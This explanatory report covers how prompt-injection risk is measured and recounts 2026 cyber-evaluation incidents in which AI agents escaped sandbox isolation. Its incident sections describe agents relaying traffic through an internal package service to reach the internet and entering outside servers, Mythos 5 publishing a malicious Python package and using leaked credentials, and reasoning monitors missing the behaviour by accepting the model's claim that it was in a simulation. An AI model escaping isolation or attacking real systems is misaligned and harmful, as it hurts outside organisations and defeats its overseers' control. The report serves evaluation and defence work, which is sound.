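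Many benchmarks use fixed attack texts. ASB's five basic forms of prompt injection, for instance, all attach the same kind of instruction to other text and differ mainly in what surrounds it. Developers can train a model or filter to recognise such patterns, but an adaptive attacker reads the refusal, changes the text and tries again, as Chen and colleagues' automated attacker did.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of an older model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

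If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The measured rate is close to 38% for ten attempts but far below 99% for 100. Some of the attacker's goals were probably easy to reach and others nearly impossible, so further attempts at the hard ones achieved little. A tester therefore has to measure the risk from many attempts rather than calculate it from the success rate of one.

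Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is far lower than the 33.6% after ten, but Gray Swan may have used different attacks in the two tests.

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it proves that the attack is possible against that version with those settings, even if every later attempt fails.

### Weak permissions and missing safeguards

For an attack to do harm, the model has to make a harmful tool call and the software around it has to carry the call out:

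P(harm) = P(harmful call) × P(software carries it out, given the call)

The job marketplace's database account had full permissions, and TicketOracle's tool would open any address. In both studies, almost any harmful call the model made would therefore succeed, so the measured success rate was essentially the rate at which the model made such calls. This is a good way to study a model, but the deletion attack's 100% success rate does not apply to a chatbot that uses a read-only database account, because that account cannot delete a table.

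Removing safeguards can also make a model look much worse than it would be in use. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on a model without the instructions and controls that its customers' versions have. When it later put the model into ChatGPT's normal software with the normal system prompt, the model's tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure fell, in the largest reduction by a factor of more than 100.

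To know its own risk, a company has to test its own setup. TechRepublic recommends that the test include connectors, document search, file uploads and browsing tools, and that the company log every tool call and permission decision. Such a test is more useful to the company than a benchmark score, but less useful to anyone else.

Once a provider replaces or withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of its July incident and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders now have to rely on the records that OpenAI and its chosen reviewers kept.

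### When the isolation failed

The incidents in 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. The models were told to break into a target, and they ran without the filters that normally block such work. An agent in a prompt-injection test starts with an ordinary task, so it is less likely to try to escape the test environment. It still needs the same isolation, because the planted text is meant to make it do something harmful.

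| Organisation | Isolation that was missing | Effects outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The sandbox could reach a shared service that had internet access | Agents entered dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data |
| Anthropic | A wrong setting in a partner's environment left the internet open | In four incidents, models gained access to other organisations' systems; one downloaded user data and deleted records |
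| AISI | Testers had switched internet access on | An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project; the maintainer refused it |

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the sandbox could still reach an internal service for installing software packages that could download from the internet. Agents used previously unknown flaws to make this service send requests for them, much as an attacker does with TicketOracle's page-fetching tool. Blocking an agent's own traffic is not enough if the agent can reach a service with wider access.

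In Anthropic's case, the models had internet access without having to break out of anything, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic admits to relying mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

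AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. They had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

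None of the three organisations had a live monitor that stopped these runs. AISI's general security system detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then ended every run within an hour. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not use them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

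Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. It reports that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out one set in which the models also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts.

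Impossible tasks made the agents' misbehavior worse. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents misbehaved in other runs too. Anthropic now requires testers to confirm that every task has a solution.

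The agents' contact with one another also affected the measurements. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the package service, and some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent, so a confidence interval calculated from them would be too narrow.

All three organisations have changed how they test. AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI is building its network so that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet. It also requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has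 built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, rather than claiming that it has no internet access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and could lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

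### Models that think they are in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show about GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

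More realistic data might help, but it also creates a danger if the isolation fails. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it.

A model may also act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic attributed the model's behaviour to this, but it has since withdrawn that conclusion. When its researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

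Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted similarly in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would act this way on a real network, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

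Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's stated belief that the environment was simulated as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.
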